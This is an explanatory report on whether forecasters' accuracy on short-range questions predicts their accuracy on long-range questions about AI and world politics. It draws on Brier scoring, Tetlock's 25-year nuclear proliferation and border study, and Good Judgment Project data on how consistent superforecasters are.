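# Does accuracy on short-range forecasts predict accuracy on long-range forecasts about AI?

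## What does it mean for short-range accuracy to predict long-range accuracy?

Judgmental forecasting means estimating the probability of a future event by weighing evidence and precedent, usually where no reliable statistical model exists. Psychologists have scored such forecasts against outcomes for decades, and tournaments now identify the most accurate forecasters. These forecasters mostly earned their records on questions that were resolved within months. Policymakers and researchers would like to know what they think about artificial intelligence in 2050 or 2100, and whether a good record on the near future is a reason to believe them.

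The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) shows why it matters whether short-range accuracy predicts long-range accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in 2022 with domain experts and superforecasters (generalists with top records in earlier tournaments). The AI experts gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and the superforecasters gave 0.38%, according to Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). A gap that large can change a policy conclusion. The interviewer cited Matt Clancy's analysis of whether the returns to science are good, in which the results changed a great deal depending on which group's forecasts he used. The extinction question doesn't close until 2100, so Clancy could not use the outcome to choose between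 the two groups' forecasts.

Without long-range scores, people rely on reputation, and Karger gave one reason to favor superforecasters and one to favor experts. Superforecasters have been accurate on short-range geopolitical questions. But if AI is changing so fast that only people at the frontier of the field can follow it, that record may count for little and experts deserve more weight. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the same problem. Its writer normally adopts the crowd's view on forecasting sites and would like to do so for existential risk, but finds that nobody knows whether short-range skill extends to questions that far ahead. Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI results with the institute, conceded that nobody had evaluated superforecasters over such a long period before.

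### Questions, horizons and scores

A forecasting question asks for the probability of an event that can be checked later. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) gives this example: will the United Nations General Assembly recognise a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011? Once that date arrives, the question resolves and everyone who forecast on it can be scored. A question's horizon is the time between the forecast and the date the question resolves. For the Palestinian question it was a few weeks at most, because the tournament the paper studied opened that same September. The XPT question about AI and extinction had three closing dates, 2030, 2050 and 2100, so forecasts made in 2022 had horizons of 8, 28 and 78 years. Short-range questions have horizons of up to three years, medium-range ones four to nine, and long-range ones ten or more.

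The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 75% chance scores 0.0625 (0.25 squared) if it happens and 0.5625 (0.75 squared) if it does not. Answering 50% to every yes-or-no question always scores 0.25, which makes 0.25 a useful baseline for a forecaster who knows nothing. Some studies, including that of Mellers and colleagues, add the squared differences for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score, so scores from different studies are comparable only on the same scale.

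Forecasters gain nothing by exaggerating under this rule. Someone who believes an event is 75% likely expects a score of 0.1875 if they report 75%, and a worse score of 0.25 if they report 100%.

Calibration and discrimination both improve a forecaster's Brier score. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 30% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 30% happen. Discrimination is how well a forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not. Suppose that 30% of the events in a set happen. A forecaster who says 30% every time has perfect calibration, no discrimination, and a score of 0.21. Another forecaster sorts the same events into a half where 10% happen and a half where 50% happen, and gives those probabilities. This forecaster is just as well calibrated and gets a better score,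 0.17. Allan Murphy worked out the general relation in 1973, and *How to measure metacognition* gives it in the form that psychologists use, in which the Brier score equals the variability of the outcomes, plus a penalty for poor calibration, minus a credit for discrimination. The variability (0.21 in the example) depends on the questions, so forecasters cannot change it.

A superforecaster is a generalist with an exceptionally low Brier score on a particular kind of question. The Good Judgment Project, a research team that entered a series of tournaments for the US intelligence community between 2011 and 2015, gave the title to the most accurate 2% of its forecasters each year (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, 2023). The questions were mostly geopolitical, and *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) reports that they looked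 a few weeks to several months ahead. Superforecaster status is therefore good evidence of skill at forecasting world politics over a few months, but citing it in an argument about 2100 adds the assumption that this skill carries over.

### Three claims that people run together

That assumption can take several forms. Discussions of whether skill carries over to the long range tend to mix up these claims:

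(a) Everyone's accuracy falls as the horizon grows.

(b) The order of individuals stays the same, so that whoever beats their peers on short-range questions also beats them on long-range ones.

(c) A group that wins on short-range questions, such as superforecasters against domain experts, also wins on long-range ones.

Evidence that accuracy falls at longer horizons is the easiest to find, but it helps least in choosing which forecasters to believe. Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024) describes an analysis of economic forecasters whose error bands were wider than events justified at horizons of less than a year and far too narrow at one to two years. Because this result is for the forecasters as a group, it is a reason to trust all of them less at two years, which is still short range, but it doesn't show which of them to trust.

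Part of the fall in accuracy at longer ranges comes from outcomes becoming more variable, not from forecasters losing skill. Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening in any given year. A forecaster who knows this rate exactly, and nothing else, says 5% for the coming year and can expect a Brier score of 0.0475. Over 20 years, the chance that the event happens at least once is 64%, so the same forecaster says 64% and can expect a worse score, 0.23.

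Whether forecasters keep the same ranking at long range is a separate question. In a made-up example, three forecasters each have an average Brier score on 100 short-range questions, and another on 100 long-range questions in each of three hypothetical worlds.

| Forecaster | Short-range score | Long-range score if the order holds | Long-range score if scores converge | Long-range score if the order reverses |
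|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.228 | 0.28 |
| Ben | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.230 | 0.23 |
| Chloe | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.232 | 0.18 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.230 | 0.23 |

The long-range average is 0.23 in all of these worlds, up from 0.15, so a study that reported only average accuracy at each horizon would get the same results in each.

If the forecasters' ranking stays the same, every score is still worse by 0.08 on long-range questions. Ana is much less accurate about the distant future than about next year. Her long-range score is close to the 0.25 that someone would get by always saying 50%, but she is still the best forecaster to ask.

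Where the scores converge, Ana is still first and Chloe still last, so the rank correlation between short-range and long-range scores is perfect. But only 0.004 now separates the two, and a single question can account for that. If Ana said 70% on one of the 100 questions and Chloe said 50%, the outcome of that question moves the gap between their average scores by 0.004. It would take 25 such questions to erase Ana's short-range lead of 0.10. Another hundred long-range questions could easily put the three forecasters in a different order. We would expect scores to converge like this if there is little information about the distant future, because careful forecasters would move towards the base rate (how often events of that kind have happened in the past), making their answers and scores similar.

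Forecasters may also get similar scores on short-range questions. Karger pointed out in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris that an exponential curve is hard to tell from a flat line near its beginning. Two people with opposite views of the century may give nearly the same forecast for next year, so next year's outcome cannot show which of them understands the century better.

A reversal requires a habit that helps at one horizon and hurts at the other, and leaning on the status quo is a plausible candidate. For the earlier example of an event with a 5% yearly chance, a cautious forecaster might say 2% for one year and 20% for twenty, while a bolder one might say 15% and 60%. Over one year, the cautious forecaster has the better expected score, 0.048 against 0.058. Over twenty years, the cautious forecaster's expected score is 0.42 and the bolder one's is 0.23, so choosing between them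 by their expected one-year scores would pick the worse long-range forecaster.

The dispute over AI risk is between groups, and short-range accuracy could predict long-range accuracy among individuals without predicting it among groups. Suppose the ranking of individuals within each group stays exactly the same on long-range questions. Those questions might still depend on something that all the experts have and the superforecasters lack, such as knowledge of how a technology tends to develop over decades. The superforecasters' average Brier score, where lower is better, could then go from 0.14 on short-range questions to 0.24 on long-range ones while the experts' average went from 0.17 to 0.22. The experts would have overtaken the superforecasters without any change in the ranking within either group. The gap between two groups could also stay the same while the rankings within each change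 at random. Researchers picked the superforecasters for their short-range scores, but nobody picks AI researchers that way, so a superforecaster lead on short-range questions is partly built into the comparison.

### Why direct evidence is scarce

A direct test of the claims about individuals or groups requires the same people to forecast comparable questions at both horizons, and the long-range questions must have resolved. Few studies come close to meeting these conditions.

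The obvious obstacle to testing this is the wait. In the tournament that Mellers and Stone's team analysed, 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 events in two years, but those data don't show how well the same people forecast ten years ahead. The XPT was meant to fill that gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* lists as one of its aims measuring, "in the coming decades", how accuracy in 2024, 2030 and 2050 correlates. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes when the first batch came due, all of them short-range, and that the next batch resolves in 2030. By 2050 many of the participants will have lost interest, retired or died, and those who remain may not be typical of the original group.

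Comparable questions are also hard to find. Short-range questions tend to be about things that are already measured, such as oil prices or votes. The long-range questions that people most want answered are about events with few or no precedents. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the field as one with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies", because the questions that can be scored quickly are of debatable relevance and the relevant ones may take decades to resolve. Precedents are scarce even for ordinary geopolitics. Mellers and colleagues give the example of the Syrian civil war, which analysts can compare only with a small and very mixed set of earlier civil wars. If forecasters ranked differently on oil-price questions than on questions about the year 2050, a researcher could not tell whether the longer horizon or the change of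 subject caused the difference.

The outcomes of long-range questions are also correlated. A hundred questions about AI in 2050 might all depend on whether progress sped up or stalled in the 2030s. A forecaster who guessed that correctly would then score well on all hundred, and the set would provide about as much evidence of skill as a handful of independent questions.

Accuracy is even harder to judge on rare events. If AI has not caused extinction by 2100, the experts' 3% will get a Brier score of 0.0009 and the superforecasters' 0.38% a score of about 0.00001, a difference of less than 0.001. For an ordinary event that happens, forecasts of 70% and 50% differ by 0.16, about 180 times as much. Scoring the extinction forecasts is also only possible if humanity survives, so the superforecasters would always come out ahead, even if 3% had been the better estimate. Karger's example was a set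 of events that each have a one-in-a-billion chance. Almost certainly none of them will happen, so no one could tell from the outcomes whether a forecast of 1% or one in a million was more accurate.

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) found that most older forecasts were too vague to judge or lacked stated probabilities, which makes it hard to use them instead of waiting for new long-range forecasts to resolve. He thought that data from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose earlier study of experts asked questions with horizons of up to 25 years, might come closest to what a test requires.

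## What did Tetlock's studies find about expert forecasts up to 25 years ahead?

Philip Tetlock recalls in *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock* that in 1984 American liberals feared Ronald Reagan would provoke a nuclear confrontation, while conservatives thought the Soviet system could not change. Neither side foresaw Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, yet afterwards each could explain why events had proved it right. Tetlock then began collecting experts' probabilities before events happened so that he could check them later. By 2003 he had more than 82,000 predictions from 284 people in politics, universities, business and journalism, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*. He published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*.

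### Expert Political Judgment

Each expert made predictions about two countries within their field and two outside it, so Tetlock could compare specialists with "dilettantes", who were experts on something else. A typical question asked whether a country's economic growth over the next five years would speed up, slow down or stay about the same. Because the options covered every possible answer, Tetlock could calculate how well random guessing would do. He also compared the experts with simple statistical rules.

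The experts barely beat random guessing. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* lists the book's scores on a scale where higher is better: −0.01 for random guessing, 0.00 for the experts, 0.035 for a cautious extrapolation of each case's recent past, and 0.07 for the best statistical model. The experts did better than rules that repeated the base rates of the recent past. The only base-rate rule that tied with them used the frequencies of the study period itself, which nobody could have known in advance. Specialists did about as well as dilettantes, and both were overconfident. Tetlock says in the fireside chat that events experts called 85% likely happened about 65% to 70% of the time.

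Thinking style separated good forecasters from bad ones better than credentials did. Using labels from an essay by Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock called experts who apply one big theory to everything "hedgehogs" and those who combine many small ideas and doubt all of them "foxes." Foxes scored 0.015 and hedgehogs scored −0.025, which is worse than guessing. Foxes forecast better inside their own fields than outside them, while hedgehogs did worse on the countries they knew best.

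The gap between foxes and hedgehogs also depended on the horizon. In *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's book, LeCompte reports that foxes did better on both short-term and long-term questions, and that hedgehogs were notably weak at long-term forecasts in their own field. Hedgehogs overestimated change more than foxes did, and extending one theory further into the future is likely to make that error larger. Choosing long-range forecasters by depth of knowledge alone could therefore favor the kind of expert who forecast worst in Tetlock's sample.

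LeCompte also reports that individuals who beat their peers on short-term questions beat them on long-term ones too. This is direct evidence that individuals' relative accuracy persists as the horizon grows, but only from short-range questions to the near end of the medium range. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that "short-term" in the book meant one to two years and "long-term" usually meant three to five.

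### Did the book show that forecasting fails beyond five years?

Many readers concluded that the experts' accuracy fell to about chance on longer-range questions, and Tetlock encouraged this reading. In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and Dan Gardner wrote that the accuracy of the experts' predictions had "declined toward chance five years out". Open Philanthropy checked the underlying scores and found a smaller decline than this phrase suggests. Tetlock's original book on the studies, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), could show little about longer horizons, because only a few of his 10-year questions and none of his 25-year questions had resolved by then.

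The 25-year questions became fully scorable in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues reported the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024). They also corrected the common reading of the book, writing that it "presented no data bearing directly on" whether forecasting is futile beyond three or five years.

### The 25-year study

Tetlock put the long-range questions to 13 people in 1988 and to 34 in 1997, asking for probabilities over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Both groups estimated how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare that it had nuclear weapons and confirm this with a test explosion. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about secessions and boundary changes between states.

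Tetlock and his colleagues call these topics "slow-motion variables" because they rarely change over long periods. They wanted moderately difficult questions, not ones that were nearly impossible, such as who will be US president in 25 years, or too easy, such as whether Iceland will build a nuclear bomb. They therefore left out most countries and kept those with a current or past nuclear weapons program, an active territorial dispute or some other plausible route to change.

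Proliferation experts were people who said that nuclear weapons, strategy or proliferation made up a good part of their career. Those in the 1997 group also had to have written on the topic. There were 4 proliferation experts in 1988 and 11 in 1997, plus 9 experts on borders. The "non-experts" were highly educated generalists. The table shows the average Brier scores (lower is better), along with the score from always forecasting the true event rate for that horizon, which no forecaster could have known.

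| Topic and horizon | Events that happened | Experts | Non-experts | Always stating the event rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Proliferation, 10 years | 10% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Proliferation, 25 years | 12% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

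Across all horizons, the proliferation experts scored 0.034 and the non-experts 0.057. The average gap was 0.40 standard deviations and was statistically significant. On borders, experts scored 0.097 and non-experts 0.092, a difference that could be due to chance.

The proliferation experts outperformed non-experts mainly through better discrimination, meaning they were better at telling which countries would get nuclear weapons and which would not. Both groups were well calibrated. For countries that got nuclear weapons, the experts' average 25-year forecast was 72%, compared with 52% for non-experts. For countries that did not, the averages were 9% and 13%. Of the experts' forecasts above 50%, 23% were for events that never happened, compared with 45% for non-experts.

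The significance test makes this evidence look stronger than it is. It treats 126 combinations of country and horizon as separate observations, but these are 42 questions at three overlapping horizons, and 19 of the 21 candidates in 1988 were also on the 1997 list. The five positive outcomes at 25 years come from three countries: India and Pakistan, which tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea, which first tested one in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea each count twice, once for each year in which the question was asked.

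### Does an early lead last?

Forecasts about both proliferation and borders became less accurate as the horizon lengthened. In the study's regressions, each extra year added about 0.002 to the Brier score on proliferation and 0.005 on borders.

Outcomes also become more variable at longer horizons, as the earlier example of an event with a 5% yearly chance showed. The event-rate column in the table measures this variability, which rises by 0.08 on both topics between 5 and 25 years. The border forecasters' scores rose by a similar 0.09, leaving them only slightly ahead of the event-rate rule at 25 years. The proliferation experts' scores rose by just 0.03, so although they were no better than the rule at five years, they had half its error at 25.

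Experts were more accurate than the other group at first when forecasting proliferation, and accuracy on that topic declined slowly. Neither group was more accurate at first when forecasting border changes, and accuracy declined quickly. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that accuracy may decline more slowly for forecasters who do well at the start, which is the finding closest to this report's question.

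A later reanalysis in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), a reply to commentaries on the study, points the same way. It measured discrimination by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that did not. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. As the forecast range grew from 5 to 25 years, AUC on proliferation questions fell from 0.98 to 0.97 for experts and from 0.93 to 0.89 for non-experts, so the experts' lead widened. On border questions, AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.75 for both experts and non-experts.

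This is weak evidence that an early lead lasts, because it compares only two topics, which differ in many ways besides who led early. Nuclear programs may be easier to forecast than borders at every horizon. Timing also mattered, because four of the nine border changes came after the first ten years, and forecasters had given those four little probability. Only one of the five positive proliferation outcomes came that late.

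The early lead depends on one country, Pakistan, whose test was the only proliferation event within five years of either set of forecasts. The reply says that a decision-maker who acted whenever an expert's five-year forecast reached 30% would have caught 82% of proliferation events. With one event and eleven experts, that means nine of the eleven put the chance of proliferation in Pakistan at 30% or more.

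The study also compares groups, but people often need to choose between individual forecasters. Its main text doesn't report the correlation between individuals' scores at five years and at 25. The overlap between horizons would inflate that correlation anyway. The questions covered the chance of an event within 5, 10 and 25 years, so Pakistan's 1998 nuclear test settled the 1997 question for all three. Anyone who gave Pakistan a high probability in 1997 therefore scored better at all three horizons because of one judgment. A fairer test would use only the questions still open after five years and score people on what happened between then and year 25. The data are available on request, so somebody could run this test, but with 47 forecasters and so few events the result would be very uncertain.

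Averaging many forecasts helped on both topics, and helped most at 25 years. Tetlock and his coauthors compared a simple average with a more elaborate method that gives extra weight to information only some forecasters seem to have. The elaborate method did best at 5 and 10 years, and the simple average did slightly better at 25. They suggest that disagreement at 25 years is mostly random error, which averaging removes. If that is right, asking more people would improve long-range forecasts more than finding the best individual forecaster.

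### How forecasters stretched their estimates

Forecasters at 25 years have to judge how risk builds up as well as how high it is now. If the chance of an event is the same in every period and the periods are independent, the chance of at least one event in T periods is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

where f is the chance in one period. A 20% chance over five years becomes 36% over ten years and 67% over 25. People often fail to raise their estimates enough as the period lengthens. Most of those who gave a five-year probability of 10% or more did so here, and their later forecasts fell below what the formula implied. The proliferation experts came closest to it, and they were also the most accurate.

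The formula is only a good guide if the risk is constant. Tetlock and colleagues point out that forecasters who follow it closely are more exposed when event rates suddenly change. They suggest that the habits that win short-range tournaments may leave people vulnerable in long-range ones. The study can't test this, because constant risk turned out to be a reasonable assumption for the topics and period it covered.

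### Projecting accuracy to 50 and 100 years

The authors also fitted a curve to the scores, separately for each group and topic, and extended it past the data. The curve is log-logistic:

Brier score at horizon t = 1 / (1 + (t/α)^(−β))

The score starts at 0, because a forecaster knows the present, and rises towards 1 as the horizon lengthens. α is the horizon at which the score reaches 0.5, and β controls how steeply the score rises. Each time the horizon doubles, the ratio of the score to one minus the score is multiplied by the same factor.

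The rounded scores in the table allow a rough version of the calculation. For the proliferation experts, a curve through 0.02 at 5 years and 0.05 at 25 gives a β of about 0.59. Each doubling of the forecast horizon multiplies the ratio by about 1.5, so the score reaches roughly 0.07 at 50 years and 0.11 at 100. The same method gives the non-experts a score of about 0.17 at 100 years. In the authors' own fits, both groups' proliferation forecasts still beat a constant 50% forecast, which scores 0.25, after a century. On borders, both groups reach 0.25 just after 50 years.

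These projections are weakly supported. Each curve has two parameters and is fitted to three horizons, so the data hardly constrain its shape beyond 25 years. Its ceiling of 1 is also odd, since a forecaster would score 1 only by being certain and wrong every time. A score of 0.25 is also easy to beat when events are rare. If 12% of events happen, always forecasting 12% scores about 0.11.

### Forecasts of nuclear war

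In 1997 Tetlock also asked his 34 forecasters how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. The last answer resolves in 2097. The average forecasts were:

| Horizon | Proliferation experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No war occurred, so the experts' lower forecasts scored better at 10 and 25 years, with an average Brier score of 0.01 against 0.06. The researchers had hoped to use such a record to choose between forecasts for 2047 and 2097. But the two groups gave nearly the same forecasts for those dates, so the experts' better record doesn't help choose between them.

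The record depends on a single outcome, even though it contains 34 answers, because all of them are about a nuclear war that did not happen. Rescoring the forecasts as if a war had broken out between 1997 and 2007 gives the experts an average of 0.85 and the non-experts 0.73. With a war between 2007 and 2022, the scores are 0.40 and 0.37, so the experts do worse in both cases. Any group that is more dismissive of a disaster than others are will score worse if the disaster occurs, however good its reasons were.

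The authors recommend logarithmic scoring for such questions. A forecaster who gives probability f to an event that happens gets a penalty of −ln(f). If the event occurs, forecasts of 1% and 0.01% get almost the same Brier score, 0.98 and 1.00, but their logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 9.2. Logarithmic scoring therefore gives a much larger penalty to forecasters who dismiss a catastrophe that then happens. The scores still depend on which events happened to occur.

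Tetlock's team also tested other alternative histories. They asked colleagues which outcomes since 1997 could easily have gone the other way, and among the nuclear cases only Iran qualified. Experts had given Iran a 52% chance of going nuclear within 25 years and non-experts 46%, so counting Iran as a nuclear power raised the experts' effect size from 0.40 to 0.43. Assuming a wider arms race, in which Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya also got nuclear weapons, lowered it to 0.36. On borders, the experts still had no advantage when the team assumed that Quebec, Scotland or Kurdistan had seceded. The experts' advantage on proliferation therefore holds in these alternative histories, though they leave out most of what might have happened.

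### Skeptics and Meliorists

Tetlock and his co-authors acknowledge several weaknesses in the study. The long-range questions were a sideline, and few people expected forecasters to show any skill on them. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country. They had to answer in steps of ten percentage points and were told to answer zero if the chance seemed closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of their answers were zero. The measure of expertise was crude, and the authors say they biased the test by "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". Because they had only one run of history to learn from, they can't tell whether the yearly risk of nuclear war was 5% or a billion times smaller.

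The paper places its results between two views of long-range forecasting. Radical Skeptics hold that small disturbances can change the course of history in ways nobody can detect in advance, so long-range forecasting is futile and any apparent skill is luck. Moderate Meliorists think that some processes are stable enough to forecast and that some people forecast them better than others, by a margin that depends on the subject and the period. The proliferation result favors the Meliorists, since experts beat both generalists and event rates at 25 years. The border result favors the Skeptics on expertise, because knowing the field made no difference to accuracy.

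Both camps can explain away results they dislike. A Skeptic can call the proliferation result a fluke or say the topic was easy, while a Meliorist can blame rushed forecasters or an immature science of secession. To prevent this, Tetlock and his coauthors want rivals to design studies together and state in advance what results would change their minds. In their example, which concerns the effect of expertise beyond five years, Skeptics might expect an effect size of 0, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and Meliorists might expect 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.15. An effect of 0.40 would then be four standard deviations from the Skeptics' expectation and 1.3 from the Meliorists'. But neither camp had made such predictions before the results came in, and a Skeptic could still object to the choice of questions.

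Nassim Taleb, the best-known Skeptic, argues that what matters about rare disasters is their size, which tournaments on yes-or-no questions don't measure. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) replied that Taleb and his co-authors had misdescribed the aim of the research on superforecasters, and that people can improve probability estimates and raise awareness of systemic risk at the same time. *The Probability Conflation*, the response from Taleb's side, argued that expert judgment fails to reflect extreme risks and that tournaments don't fit the statistical methods for assessing them. The 25-year study can't settle this dispute because it scored only whether events happened.

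Three political scientists published commentaries on the study, each trying to explain why expertise helped on only one topic. Treisman's *What is predictable* (2024) attributes this to how regular the causes are, according to the study authors' reply. Experts have an advantage when causes are moderately regular, because generalists can also see very regular patterns and nobody can predict chaotic ones. He adds that long-range forecasting can even be easier than short-range forecasting, as with the effect of economic development on democracy. On this view, a forecaster's short-range record on one topic is a poor guide to their long-range accuracy on another unless the causes are about equally regular.

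Solingen (2024), in *Nuclear cascades or more of the same*, suggests that generalists relied on a then-popular theory that states without reliable protectors build their own bombs. The reply tested this on eight countries that the theory marked as risks but that never went nuclear. Generalists gave higher probabilities than experts for six of them, including Saudi Arabia, at 14% compared with the experts' 6%. However, they also gave 8%, compared with the experts' 4%, for twelve other places where the theory predicted no special risk, so they may just have known less about every country.

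Poast, in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, thinks the difference lies in technical knowledge. A well-read outsider can follow a border dispute in the news but is likely to misjudge how hard it is to build a bomb. He also argues that good theories make conditional forecasts. For example, John Mearsheimer's 1990 prediction that Europe would return to instability assumed that NATO would dissolve, but NATO expanded. Tetlock and colleagues agree that policymakers would gain more from knowing what would raise or lower a risk. Conditional forecasts are harder to score over 25 years, though, because they can't be checked if the condition never comes true.

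The reply also acknowledges that the result depends heavily on the choice of countries, and that the value of expertise would have been close to zero if every proliferation question had been as hard as the one about Iran.

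## Do good forecasters stay good from one year to the next?

Tetlock's 25-year study was too small to show whether any one person was reliably better than the rest. His next project, the Good Judgment Project, scored thousands of volunteers on hundreds of questions between 2011 and 2015, and many of them took part for more than one year.

### How the project chose its superforecasters

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran the tournament and chose the questions. Five university-based groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of the winning group, the Good Judgment Project. The project started with 2,246 people and randomly assigned them to 12 conditions.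 Some forecast alone, some could see the crowd's forecasts, some worked in teams and some traded in a prediction market. Within each of these four setups, people got training in probability, training in building scenarios, or no training.

Forecasters could choose which questions to answer and revise their answers until a question closed. Choosing easy questions would have improved a raw Brier score, so the researchers compared each forecaster with everyone else who answered the same question. A standardized score of −0.5 means the forecaster's Brier score was half a standard deviation better than the average for that question.

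By the end of the first year, 85 questions had closed. The researchers took the five best forecasters from each condition, 60 people in all, and described them as the top 2%. In the second year, these first superforecasters worked in five teams of 12.

Questions in the first two years stayed open for an average of 102 days, ranging from 2 to 418. The project averaged each person's score over the days a question was open, so the typical scored forecast was only about 50 days from the outcome.

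### How much of a first-place finish is luck?

Some of the 60 had been lucky. Anyone who finishes near the top of a large field probably had both skill and luck, and only the skill will help on the next set of questions. Top finishers therefore tend to score closer to the average next time, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

The size of this effect depends on reliability, the share of the differences between forecasters' scores that would reappear on a new set of similar questions. Mellers and colleagues estimated reliability at 0.88 for 743 people who took part in both years and answered 121 questions on average. They used Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people who do well on some questions also do well on others.

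Reliability rises with the number of questions, n:

R = n / (n + k)

Here k is the variance that luck adds to a single question's score, divided by the variance in skill between forecasters. A reliability of 0.88 at 121 questions gives a k of about 16.5, so skill and luck contribute equally to the variance in forecasters' average scores after 16 or 17 questions.

Suppose 100 forecasters enter a tournament like this one. Their long-run Brier scores average 0.15, with a standard deviation of 0.03, and luck on any one question has a standard deviation of about 0.12. The winner usually finishes about 2.5 standard deviations ahead of the average.

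| | After 20 questions | After 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Winner's score | 0.048 | 0.072 |
| Winner's expected score on the next set | 0.094 | 0.078 |
| Share of the winner's lead due to luck | 45% | 8% |

The 20-question winner has a better score than the 200-question winner but is probably the worse forecaster. The most skilled person in the field has a long-run score of about 0.075, so the 200-question winner is likely to be nearly as good as anyone available. According to Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, it takes about 100 questions to tell consistent skill from lucky guesses. The formula gives a reliability of 0.86 for 100 questions.

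A short record still helps separate the best forecasters from the worst. Mellers and colleagues picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after 25 questions had closed, when people had attempted 15 of them on average. Over the remaining 174 questions, the two groups stayed 0.54 apart on the standardized scale, almost twice the standard deviation of all 743 forecasters' averages (0.29).

Cronbach's alpha treats questions as independent, which makes these figures somewhat too high. For example, the tournament asked about the eurozone crisis more than once, so a forecaster with one lucky view of it could do well on several questions, and the formula would count that as skill.

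### What happened from one year to the next

Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* reports the best-known figures on whether good forecasters stay good. Across all forecasters, accuracy in one year correlated at 0.65 with accuracy in the next, and about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* cites the book for both figures.

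If people's skill never changed, the correlation between two years would equal the reliability of one year's scores. Forecasters averaged 121 questions over two years, or about 60 a year, which gives a reliability of 0.78. The reported correlation, 0.65, is slightly lower. Mellers and colleagues kept only people who took part in both years and made at least 30 predictions, whose scores were probably steadier than most. Kokotajlo (2019), in a blog post that accompanies the AI Impacts page, suggests that changes in the volunteers' lives also lowered the correlation. Someone who has a child or starts a new job may stop following the news for a month.

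The 70% figure is harder to reconcile with the correlation. If scores in both years followed a bell curve and correlated at 0.65, only about a quarter of one year's top 2% would be in the top 2% again. Either the book counts people as keeping their status under a looser test than staying in the top 2%, or something helped the superforecasters stay ahead.

The elite teams probably helped superforecasters stay accurate. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues found no regression to the mean among them in the second year, and *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports the same for two years in a row. Some regression should have occurred even if most of their lead was skill, so its absence suggests that they improved. Random assignment had already shown that ordinary teams make people more accurate. But the researchers moved all 60 superforecasters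 into elite teams, so nobody knows how far they would have fallen back if they had kept working as before.

Some of the year-to-year consistency among the other forecasters also came from their working conditions, because people who began in a team or in probability training generally stayed there in the second year. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.30 with teamwork and 0.17 with training, which together account for roughly an eighth of the variation in scores. Superforecasters who work alone on a survey about the year 2100 lack some of the help that contributed to their records.

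### The 300-day claim

Superforecasters are often said to see three times as far ahead as other people. This claim also comes from *Superforecasting*, which reports that over the four years of the tournament, superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than regular forecasters were 100 days ahead. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, described a fivefold advantage, telling a seminar that superforecasters did about as well 400 days out as regular people did about 80 days out. That figure came from Mark Steyvers's curves, which plot correct warnings against false alarms. Such curves measure discrimination and ignore calibration.

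Published scores from the tournament's second year show a similar pattern over shorter periods. The table covers questions that stayed open for at least a month and uses the doubled Brier scale, on which always forecasting 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.50.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Teams with probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
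| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

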